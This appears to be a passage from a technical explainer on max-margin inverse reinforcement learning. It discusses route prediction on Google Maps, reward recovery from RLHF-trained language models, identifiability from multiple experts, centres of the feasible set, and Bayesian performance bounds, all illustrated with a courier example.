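We can also estimate how much the comparisons between strategies contribute. For any 12 costs we pick, at least one of the 100 strategies on record has the lowest cost. The regions that the comparisons allow for the 100 environments therefore together cover the full range of possible costs, and the average region takes up at least a hundredth of it. A region of that size with the same proportions as the full range would still let each of the 12 costs vary over a width of 4.1 instead of 6. The inequalities on final answers narrow the region further, by an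 amount that depends on the agent's mistakes. But a typical error of 0.3 probably depends a great deal on where in the region the program places the estimate, which the published formula leaves unclear.

### A second comparison and a test on YouTube

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also compared their method, with λ = 0, against two earlier max-margin methods by Choi and Kim for agents that can't observe the true state. The comparison used four environments and two states, with costs between 5 and 25. Choi and Kim's methods need to know how reliable the agent's readings are and what the agent believes at every step. With correct information, they had about 27% less error than Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method. When Choi and Kim's methods were given a wrong model of the readings, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's had about 60% less error, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows what the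 agent could see.

The error in this comparison is the difference between the strategy's expected total cost under the estimated costs and under the true ones, divided by the true total. It doesn't measure how accurate the individual costs are. Suppose the agent makes two kinds of mistake equally often, with true costs of 10 and 20. Estimates of 20 and 10 give the same total, so the error by this measure is zero, although the relative error of the estimates is 0.63.

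The paper's real-world test used about 140,000 YouTube videos in 18 categories. It treated each category as an environment and that category's viewers as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action was one of six combinations of comment volume and the balance of likes and dislikes after two days. The inequalities had a solution, so viewers' behaviour was consistent with the model.

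The researchers then fitted costs to 80% of the videos in nine categories with enough data, and used them to predict behaviour in the other 20%. They compared a max-margin estimate with one that treats attention as a limited resource and measures its cost by entropy. In seven categories, both estimates predicted frequencies within 0.3 of the real ones, on two distance scales that run from 0 to 1. The max-margin estimate did better in two categories.

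These predictions are weak evidence about the costs. The method starts from the frequencies in the training data and changes an action only if another would have a lower cost under the estimate. But under any feasible costs, every recorded action has the lowest cost or ties for it. If the mix of popular and unpopular videos stays the same and there are no ties, the method therefore predicts the training frequencies, whichever feasible costs it uses. A wide margin helps when the mix changes slightly, because the action with the lowest cost then stays the same. That could explain the max-margin estimate's advantage even if its costs are no closer to what viewers care about.

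### Drivers on Google Maps

Nobody knows the true weights of real drivers either, but large route datasets can be used to test how well max-margin rewards predict behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* used trips made with navigation switched on. The full road network has 200 million states, so the paper compared most methods on a smaller set of metropolitan areas. In the driving results below, an exact match means that the predicted route was the same as the driver's from start to finish, and overlap is the proportion of road segments on either route that were on both.

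| Method | Reward | Exact match | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | by hand | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Fastest route with penalties | by hand | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Maximum margin planning | linear | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| Bayesian IRL | linear | 45.2% | 69.5% |
| Maximum entropy | linear | 45.2% | 69.4% |
| Maximum margin planning | sparse linear | 48.5% | 70.7% |
| Bayesian IRL | sparse linear | 49.0% | 70.8% |
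| Maximum entropy | sparse linear | 49.2% | 70.9% |

With a linear reward, MMP was no better than engineers' hand-designed penalties, and its routes overlapped with real ones slightly less than the fastest routes did. On two-wheeler trips, however, it beat the hand-designed penalties, with 46.9% exact matches against 44.8%, though maximum entropy reached 49.1%. In driving overlap, it trailed maximum entropy by about 4 percentage points, close to the 3.5-point gap in Pittsburgh. The researchers say that MMP "lacks robustness to real-world noise", and it did worse than both probabilistic methods with every type of reward they tried.

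The three methods differ in how much randomness they assume. The researchers show that all three are special cases of a single algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which models a traveller who chooses with some randomness for the first H steps and then follows the best path to the destination. MMP has H = 0, Bayesian IRL has H = 1 and maximum entropy has no limit on H. This description treats the margin losses as part of the reward. In the table, nearly all of the improvement comes from the first random step. With a linear reward, going from H = 0 to H = 1 adds 2.8 percentage points of exact matches, and moving from H = 1 to maximum entropy adds nothing.

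A short random horizon gives most of maximum entropy's accuracy with less computation. The best version of the new algorithm, which combined a neural network with the sparse linear reward, matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 46.8% for the corresponding max-margin method.

The choice of reward had a larger effect than the choice of method. Replacing the linear reward with a sparse one, in which most entries are zero, added 6.1 points to MMP's score and narrowed the gap between MMP and maximum entropy to 0.7 points. So some of what looks like noise in drivers' choices is probably a response to something the linear reward couldn't represent, as with the courier who takes B when it rains. With all three methods, the linear reward failed to predict the exact route more than half the time, so its weights may be a poor guide to drivers' preferences.

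### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Researchers can use language models to test IRL on a learner whose reward is known but whose behaviour nobody designed by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce text that scores highly on a reward model, which usually approximates human judgements. Researchers who run this training themselves have the reward model and can compare it with the reward that IRL recovers from the trained model's output.

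Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with rewards that discourage toxic, or abusive, text. They worked with two small models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to detect toxic text, and use the negative of its score as the true reward.
2. Fine-tune the language model with RLHF to collect more of that reward.
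3. For each prompt, pair a non-toxic response from the fine-tuned model with a toxic one from the original model.
4. Fit a reward that scores the non-toxic response higher in each pair.

The recovered reward is a weighted sum, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but its features are the numbers that the original language model uses internally to represent text. These numbers rarely have a clear meaning individually, so the weights can't be read as a list of preferences. Researchers have to judge the weights by the scores they produce.

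If x is the margin between the two responses, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair counts double. Unlike the hinge loss of MMP, this loss keeps falling as a correctly ranked pair moves further apart, and it therefore needs a limit on the weights. The printed algorithm caps their length at 1. Once every pair is in the right order, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the sum of the margins. The learned weights then depend on how many pairs of each kind are in the data.

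The setting also removes most of what makes IRL difficult in planning problems. A route planner has to compare the expert's path with every other path, and the effect of one turn depends on later turns. Here a whole response counts as one action and is compared with only one alternative, which the original model has already written, so fitting the reward is close to training an ordinary classifier on pairs. But training doesn't test whether the preferred response scores higher than every other response a model could write. Some strange text could score higher than any good answer without this showing up in the pairs.

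In a small demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half with toxic adjectives. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.745 and a recall of 0.90, which implies that it classified about 80% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was 0.40, which means it put 70% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The test sentences came from the same dataset as the training ones, so the result shows that the method works on familiar material but not how well it generalises.

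In the larger experiments on toxic comments, the recovered reward classified 84.2% of texts correctly for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% for the larger one. The paper reports that both rewards slightly outperformed the true reward at this task. This makes them useful as toxicity classifiers, but it also shows that they aren't exact copies of the true reward, which would have made the same mistakes and had the same accuracy. Accuracy on human labels measures how well a recovered reward agrees with people, whereas the original question was how well it agrees with the reward used to train the model.

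### Better classifiers, less faithful rewards

*Learning from Failures*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measures both kinds of agreement. It compares ordinary max-margin and maximum entropy IRL with "failure-aware" versions, which give extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The max-margin version requires a larger margin for these pairs. One variant identifies them using true toxicity labels, and a self-supervised variant uses the reward's own margins.

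The researchers fine-tuned four small models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they generated 20,000 pairs, each with one response from before fine-tuning and one from after, and treated the later response as the better one. These are the results for Pythia-410M. F1 combines precision and recall, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one. STARC measures distance from the true reward, so lower is better.

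| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, self-supervised | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, self-supervised | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

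In the table, the two self-supervised rewards have the best F1 scores but are the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text says that the self-supervised variant has the lowest STARC distance. The method in the last row is the best classifier of the six, and its reward is the second furthest from the true one. An auditor who chose by classification accuracy would pick that method and get a worse picture of what the model had learned to value than plain max-margin IRL gives.

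In this one-step problem, plain max-margin IRL came slightly closer to the true reward than plain maximum entropy, although maximum entropy predicted routes better on road networks. The results may differ because a one-step problem has no routes to average over, so the two methods differ only in how they penalise a small or negative margin.

The absolute distances are harder to interpret. The main formula subtracts the average score from each reward, rescales both and adds up the differences, which gives a number between 0 and 2. If the scores followed a bell curve, two unrelated rewards would be about 1.41 apart, and a distance of 0.686 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.77. But an appendix defines the distance differently, as a mean squared error after fitting one reward to the other. The main formula can also count differences that don't affect which response wins, such as a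 constant added to the score of every response to one prompt, because it subtracts only a single overall average from each reward.

*Learning from Failures* also offers a proof that larger required margins make the reward less ambiguous by shrinking the feasible set. But the set loses only short weight vectors. Any weights that rank all the pairs correctly can be scaled up until they meet every required margin, so the same directions remain. In the courier example, raising the required margin over B left the cone of possible tastes unchanged and moved the estimate further from w*. The paper's experiment doesn't support the claim either. The paper says that results varied less between training runs, but its printed spread for the STARC distance is larger for all four failure-aware methods than for the two plain ones.

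The choice of pairs had a clearer effect. When most pairs consisted of two harmless responses, every method recovered the true reward poorly, and failure-aware IRL could do worse than the plain versions. The distances fell as the share of pairs with one toxic and one non-toxic response increased. Harmless pairs are a problem because the method still treats the later response as better, although the true reward may be nearly the same for both. An observer who can choose the prompts would therefore learn more from prompts where the two models behave differently than from a larger number of ordinary prompts.

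The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards, which tests the rewards on responses that weren't in the original pairs. This test comes closest to measuring value loss. In a model with 360 million parameters, training on the true reward reduced the rate of toxic responses to about 4%, compared with about 6% for a failure-aware reward and about 9% for a plain IRL reward. Both recovered rewards still made the model much less toxic.

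## Improving or replacing the single estimate

If a max-margin estimate isn't accurate enough, the observer can collect demonstrations from different situations, choose another point in the feasible set, or keep a range of weights instead of one vector. In the courier example, new demonstrations help most.

### More varied demonstrations

Changing λ or the margin loss can change the estimate, but it doesn't remove any weights from the feasible set. A demonstration on another map can shrink that set. For example, the courier's choice in the second neighbourhood ruled out all weights that put quiet above shade.

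| | One map | Two maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width of the feasible cone | 45° | 18° |
| Max-margin weights, scaled to length 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Estimation error | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Smallest margin | 1 | 0.28 |

The margin fell as the estimate improved. Each new demonstration adds another comparison that the weights must satisfy, so the maximum margin cannot rise.

A wide margin even guarantees some ambiguity. Suppose ŵ has length 1 and a smallest margin of t, and the expert's totals are never further than L from a rival's. Turning ŵ by any angle up to arcsin(t/L) then leaves every margin at zero or above. After one map, t is 1 and L is √10, so every direction within 18 degrees of the estimate is also consistent with the walk. After two maps, the guaranteed range is only 5 degrees. A wide margin may therefore be a sign of uninformative demonstrations rather than an accurate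 estimate.

More walks along E would not have helped, because they rule out nothing new. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a sufficient condition for a new demonstrator to shrink the feasible set. An optimal demonstrator meets it if they sometimes take an action in a state where no earlier demonstrator took it. An imperfect demonstrator meets it if their declared shortfall is less than the share of time they spend on these new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if 20 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends 30% of their time on new ones, the declared shortfall has to be below 0.015 to meet the condition, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

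### Identifying a reward by choosing the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that a few demonstrations can identify a reward if the observer designs the tasks. In its setting, a person's own reward stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward to it.

Their proof uses a binary search. The observer picks one state as a reference and sets its reward to zero, which is safe because adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't affect behaviour. In every other state, the person can either stay there for ever or move to the reference state for ever. If they stay, their own reward for that state plus the task's reward must be at least zero. The observer then changes the task's reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. Each demonstration tests all the states at once, so the number of tasks depends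 on the precision required and not on the number of states. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each of them to within 0.01.

The same idea works for the courier if the observer can pay a bonus for taking a particular route. Under w*, E's lead over B is 0.4. The courier would accept a bonus of 1 or 0.5 to take B, but refuse 0.25 or 0.375, so these four offers place the lead between 0.375 and 0.5. Further offers narrow this range, and a similar search finds E's lead of 1.8 over A. The two leads determine both weights, including their scale, in the units of the bonus.

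This method needs an observer who can control the tasks and knows what the added rewards are worth to the person. Often neither condition holds. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider a setting where tasks arrive in any order and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the learner's plan is worse than the best one by more than ε.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains w*, and plans with the weights at its centre, c. Let R be the task's known weights, x the plan's feature totals and x* the totals of the person's demonstration. After a mistake, (w* + R)·(x* − x) is greater than ε. The plan looked best under the centre's weights, so (c + R)·(x* − x) is at most zero. Subtracting gives

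(w* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

So w* is in one half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half. With d features, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because the cuts never remove weights very close to w*. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of each plan's feature totals add up to at most 1, there can be at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. For two features and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes.

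This bound limits the number of mistakes but not the error in the estimate of w*. If the tasks are all alike, the algorithm soon plans well and then learns nothing more about w*. That is fine if the aim is to help the person, but not if it is to find out what the person wants.

### Two experts with the same reward

Without control over the tasks, an observer may still find two experts who share a reward but face different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse experts who follow a softmax rule, with a separate unknown reward for every state and action. Suppose the observer knows the expert's policy π exactly. For any list v of one number per state, the reward

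r(s,a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces that policy, and v is then the expert's value function (including a bonus for randomness). Here τ is a known number that sets how random the expert's choices are. One policy therefore leaves one free number per state, because the observer can't tell whether the expert chose an action for its immediate reward or for what comes later.

A second expert with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities can separate the two. Both experts have the same reward, so their formulas must agree for every state and action:

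τ ln π₁ + v₁ − γ₁P₁v₁ = τ ln π₂ + v₂ − γ₂P₂v₂.

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because a constant can be added to the reward. If no others remain, solving the equations gives the reward up to that constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run by checking whether the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. Two cats with the same tastes pass if one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5, since their four equations have rank 3. The less patient cat gives less weight to what happens after a move, so comparing the two shows how much they like the move itself.

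The rank can be misleading when the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test that allows for this error. The two cats pass it if the error in each estimated transition matrix, measured by its spectral norm, is below 0.18. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the permitted error is only 0.04. In theory, an observer can identify a reward from very similar experts, but small errors in the data can ruin the result.

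Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards can't be identified from any number of experts when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the expert does. In a 400-state gridworld with wind, demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind patterns weren't enough to identify the reward. The recovered reward still gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern, and adding more experts brought no further improvement.

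Knowing the right features can make the reward identifiable. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, the equations had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Restricting the reward to three known features made its weights exactly identifiable. This is encouraging for max-margin methods, which also use weighted features. However, the theory assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly and that the experts follow the softmax rule. Exactly optimal experts give inequalities instead of equations, so the courier's second map narrowed the cone but still left more than one possible direction.

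Outside knowledge can replace the second expert. If the observer knows the reward for one action in every state, for example because doing nothing earns zero, they have the missing number for each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state is also enough. A wrong assumption about the rewards will give an equally precise answer, so this method is only suitable when there is good reason to believe the assumption.

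### Centres of the feasible set

Without new evidence, an observer can still choose a different vector from the feasible set. Chan and colleagues describe making this choice with whatever objective suits the application, and different centres of the set suit different purposes.

The courier's cone runs from 27 to 72 degrees, measured from the shade axis. Its middle is at 49 degrees, but the max-margin direction is at 53. The margin over a rival equals the length of the difference in totals times the sine of the angle to that rival's edge of the cone. E − A is longer than E − B, so the margins over A and B are equal when the estimate is closer to A's edge. Dividing each difference by its length before finding the widest margin gives the middle of the cone instead.

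| Rule | Direction, one map | Angle from w* | Greatest possible angle from the truth | Angle from w*, two maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-margin | 53° | 16° | 27° | 3° |
| Angular centre | 49° | 12° | 23° | 1° |
| Average of feasible weights between −1 and 1 | 48° | 11° | 24° | 0° |

The zero in the last column is luck. The centres also do better here partly because w* is in the lower half of the cone. If w* were at 60 degrees, the max-margin estimate would be the closest of the three.

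With two features, the angular centre is as far as possible from the nearest edge and also minimises the worst-case angular error. With more features, different points have these two properties. If a cross-section of the cone is a thin triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 10, the point farthest from its nearest side is 0.9 above the base, but the true weights could be 9.1 away, at the tip. The centre of the smallest circle containing the triangle is 5.0 above the base and never more than 5.1 from the true weights, so it minimises the worst-case error. The average of all the points is 3.3 above the base and minimises the mean squared error if every point is equally likely to be true.

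For the courier, these refinements barely improve the estimate. If every direction in the first map's cone is equally likely, the angular centre has an average error of 11.3 degrees, compared with 11.6 for max-margin. Observing the choice in the second neighbourhood reduces the average error to 5.8 degrees, averaged over both possible choices. The angular centre also depends on the units. Measuring shade in half-blocks and converting back would move it from 49 to 44 degrees, while the max-margin direction would stay at 53.

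### Averaging rewards to choose a plan

The average reward is useful for someone who has to act without knowing which feasible reward is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that planning with the average reward minimises the average value loss. The best achievable value under each reward does not depend on the policy we choose, so minimising the average loss means maximising the policy's average value. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its average value over the rewards equals its value under the average reward.

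Suppose roadworks close E and the observer has seen only the first map. B beats A under 59% of the directions in the cone, and also under the average reward. A planner that minimises the worst-case loss would take B 59% of the time and A 41% of the time. With weights of length 1, its expected loss could never exceed 0.93, whereas always taking B could lose 1.58. But always taking B is right for this courier, so the mixture gives a worse result here. Lazzati and Metelli add that the worst-case policy is generally hard to compute.

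An average also needs a prior, and a prior that looks neutral about weights may not be neutral about behaviour. If the courier's weights pointed in a random direction, A would be best in 45% of cases, B in 43% and E in 12.5%. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can have the same kind of bias. They propose priors that make every deterministic policy equally likely, and find simple formulas for the average feasible reward, or centroid.

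For an optimal expert, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. In an unvisited state, all actions get the same reward. If the expert visits 20 states, each in at least 10% of trajectories, about 60 trajectories are enough to recover this reward exactly with 95% probability. The observer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

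The centroid is easy to compute because it mostly reflects what the expert did. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reversed the direction of every movement, and an agent following the resulting policy still tried to repeat the expert's actions. The centroid is a reasonable choice when nothing is known about the reward's form. But it doesn't use an observer's knowledge that the courier cares about shade and quiet, and it doesn't estimate the weights on those two features.

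### Keeping the whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues, in papers from 2021 and 2023, studied how to estimate the feasible set itself. With a linear reward, linear inequalities define the set, so an observer can find the smallest and largest possible value of a weight, or of a difference between two scores, by solving two linear programs. For the courier, with both weights positive and adding up to 1, the ranges are:

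| Quantity | One map | Two maps | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on shade | 0.25 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.57 |
| B's score minus A's | −1.25 to 1.67 | 0.50 to 1.67 | 1.00 |

The observer can't determine the courier's second choice from one map. With two maps, B ranks above A under every feasible weight vector, so the observer can predict the detour without choosing a point estimate.

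In an MDP, the programs use the relaxed Bellman inequalities from MMP's quadratic program and require the expert's total reward to equal the value at the start. They can therefore be as large as MMP's program, and each new question requires solving two more programs. The set still contains degenerate rewards, so the ranges for individual rewards can be too wide to be useful.

### Bayesian IRL and performance bounds

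Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007 to assign probabilities to rewards instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its likelihood as the product, over all demonstrated states and actions, of

exp(c Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q*(s,b)).

Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and c is the degree of confidence in the expert. If an expert's action would be a mistake under some reward, that reward becomes less likely but isn't ruled out.

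A program usually samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, it makes a small random change to the weights, solves the MDP again, and keeps or rejects the change by comparing the new posterior probability with the old one. After many steps, the weights it has visited are a sample from the posterior. The method can use incomplete demonstrations. It has to solve the MDP for every proposed change, but starting from the previous policy usually makes this quick.

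Brown and Niekum use the sample to measure how risky a policy is. For each sampled reward, they calculate how much less value the policy achieves than the best policy for that reward, and then sort these losses. The 95% value at risk is the level that 95% of the posterior's losses don't exceed. With 1,000 independent samples, they would report the 961st smallest loss rather than the 950th, to be 95% confident that the reported loss is at least as large as the true value at risk.

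They compare this with bounds based on feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result limits the loss to the length of the difference between the expert's totals and the policy's. When the absolute weights add up to 1, Brown and Niekum tighten this to the largest difference in any single feature, because the worst possible reward puts all its weight there. The earlier mixture of 40% A and 60% B falls short of E by 0.6 shaded blocks and 0.8 quiet ones. Here are the bounds on its loss, assuming an optimal courier and a uniform prior on the shade weight:

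| Bound | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Abbeel and Ng | 1.00 |
| Largest difference in one feature | 0.80 |
| 95% value at risk, after one map | 0.75 |
| True loss | 0.69 |

The bound of 0.80 allows for a courier who cares only about quiet, although that courier would have taken A. The value at risk is lower because it covers only rewards that fit the walk. It can also compare plans for situations that the expert never demonstrated. If E is closed, the value at risk is 1.10 for B and 1.52 for A, so B is the safer choice even before anyone sees the second map.

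Brown and Niekum report that their bound was tighter and more accurate than the feature-based one in a gridworld and a driving simulator, and that it needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. But Abbeel and Ng's bound holds for every reward of limited size, while a value at risk depends on the prior, the features and the chosen c. It also doesn't measure how bad the remaining 5% of cases could be, which may matter most for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, one of Brown and Niekum's examples.

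A robot could keep asking for demonstrations until the bound is low enough. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the robot uses the same kind of posterior and value at risk to judge when it has seen enough demonstrations.

### When a max-margin estimate is good enough

A max-margin estimate is good enough if its remaining errors don't affect the decision. To copy an optimal expert in the same environment, any vector inside the feasible set will do, and max-margin finds one without thousands of rounds of planning. The estimate is also adequate in a new environment if all feasible rewards lead to the same plan. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this condition for softmax experts. For the courier, the linear programs determine whether it holds after the second map.

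The estimate is not enough if someone wants to interpret the weights, or if feasible rewards favour different options in an important choice. In that case, a demonstration of the choice helps more than another way of finding the centre. For example, if the observer has seen only the first map and E closes, watching the courier choose once between A and B shows which one the courier prefers and narrows the cone from 45 degrees to 27.
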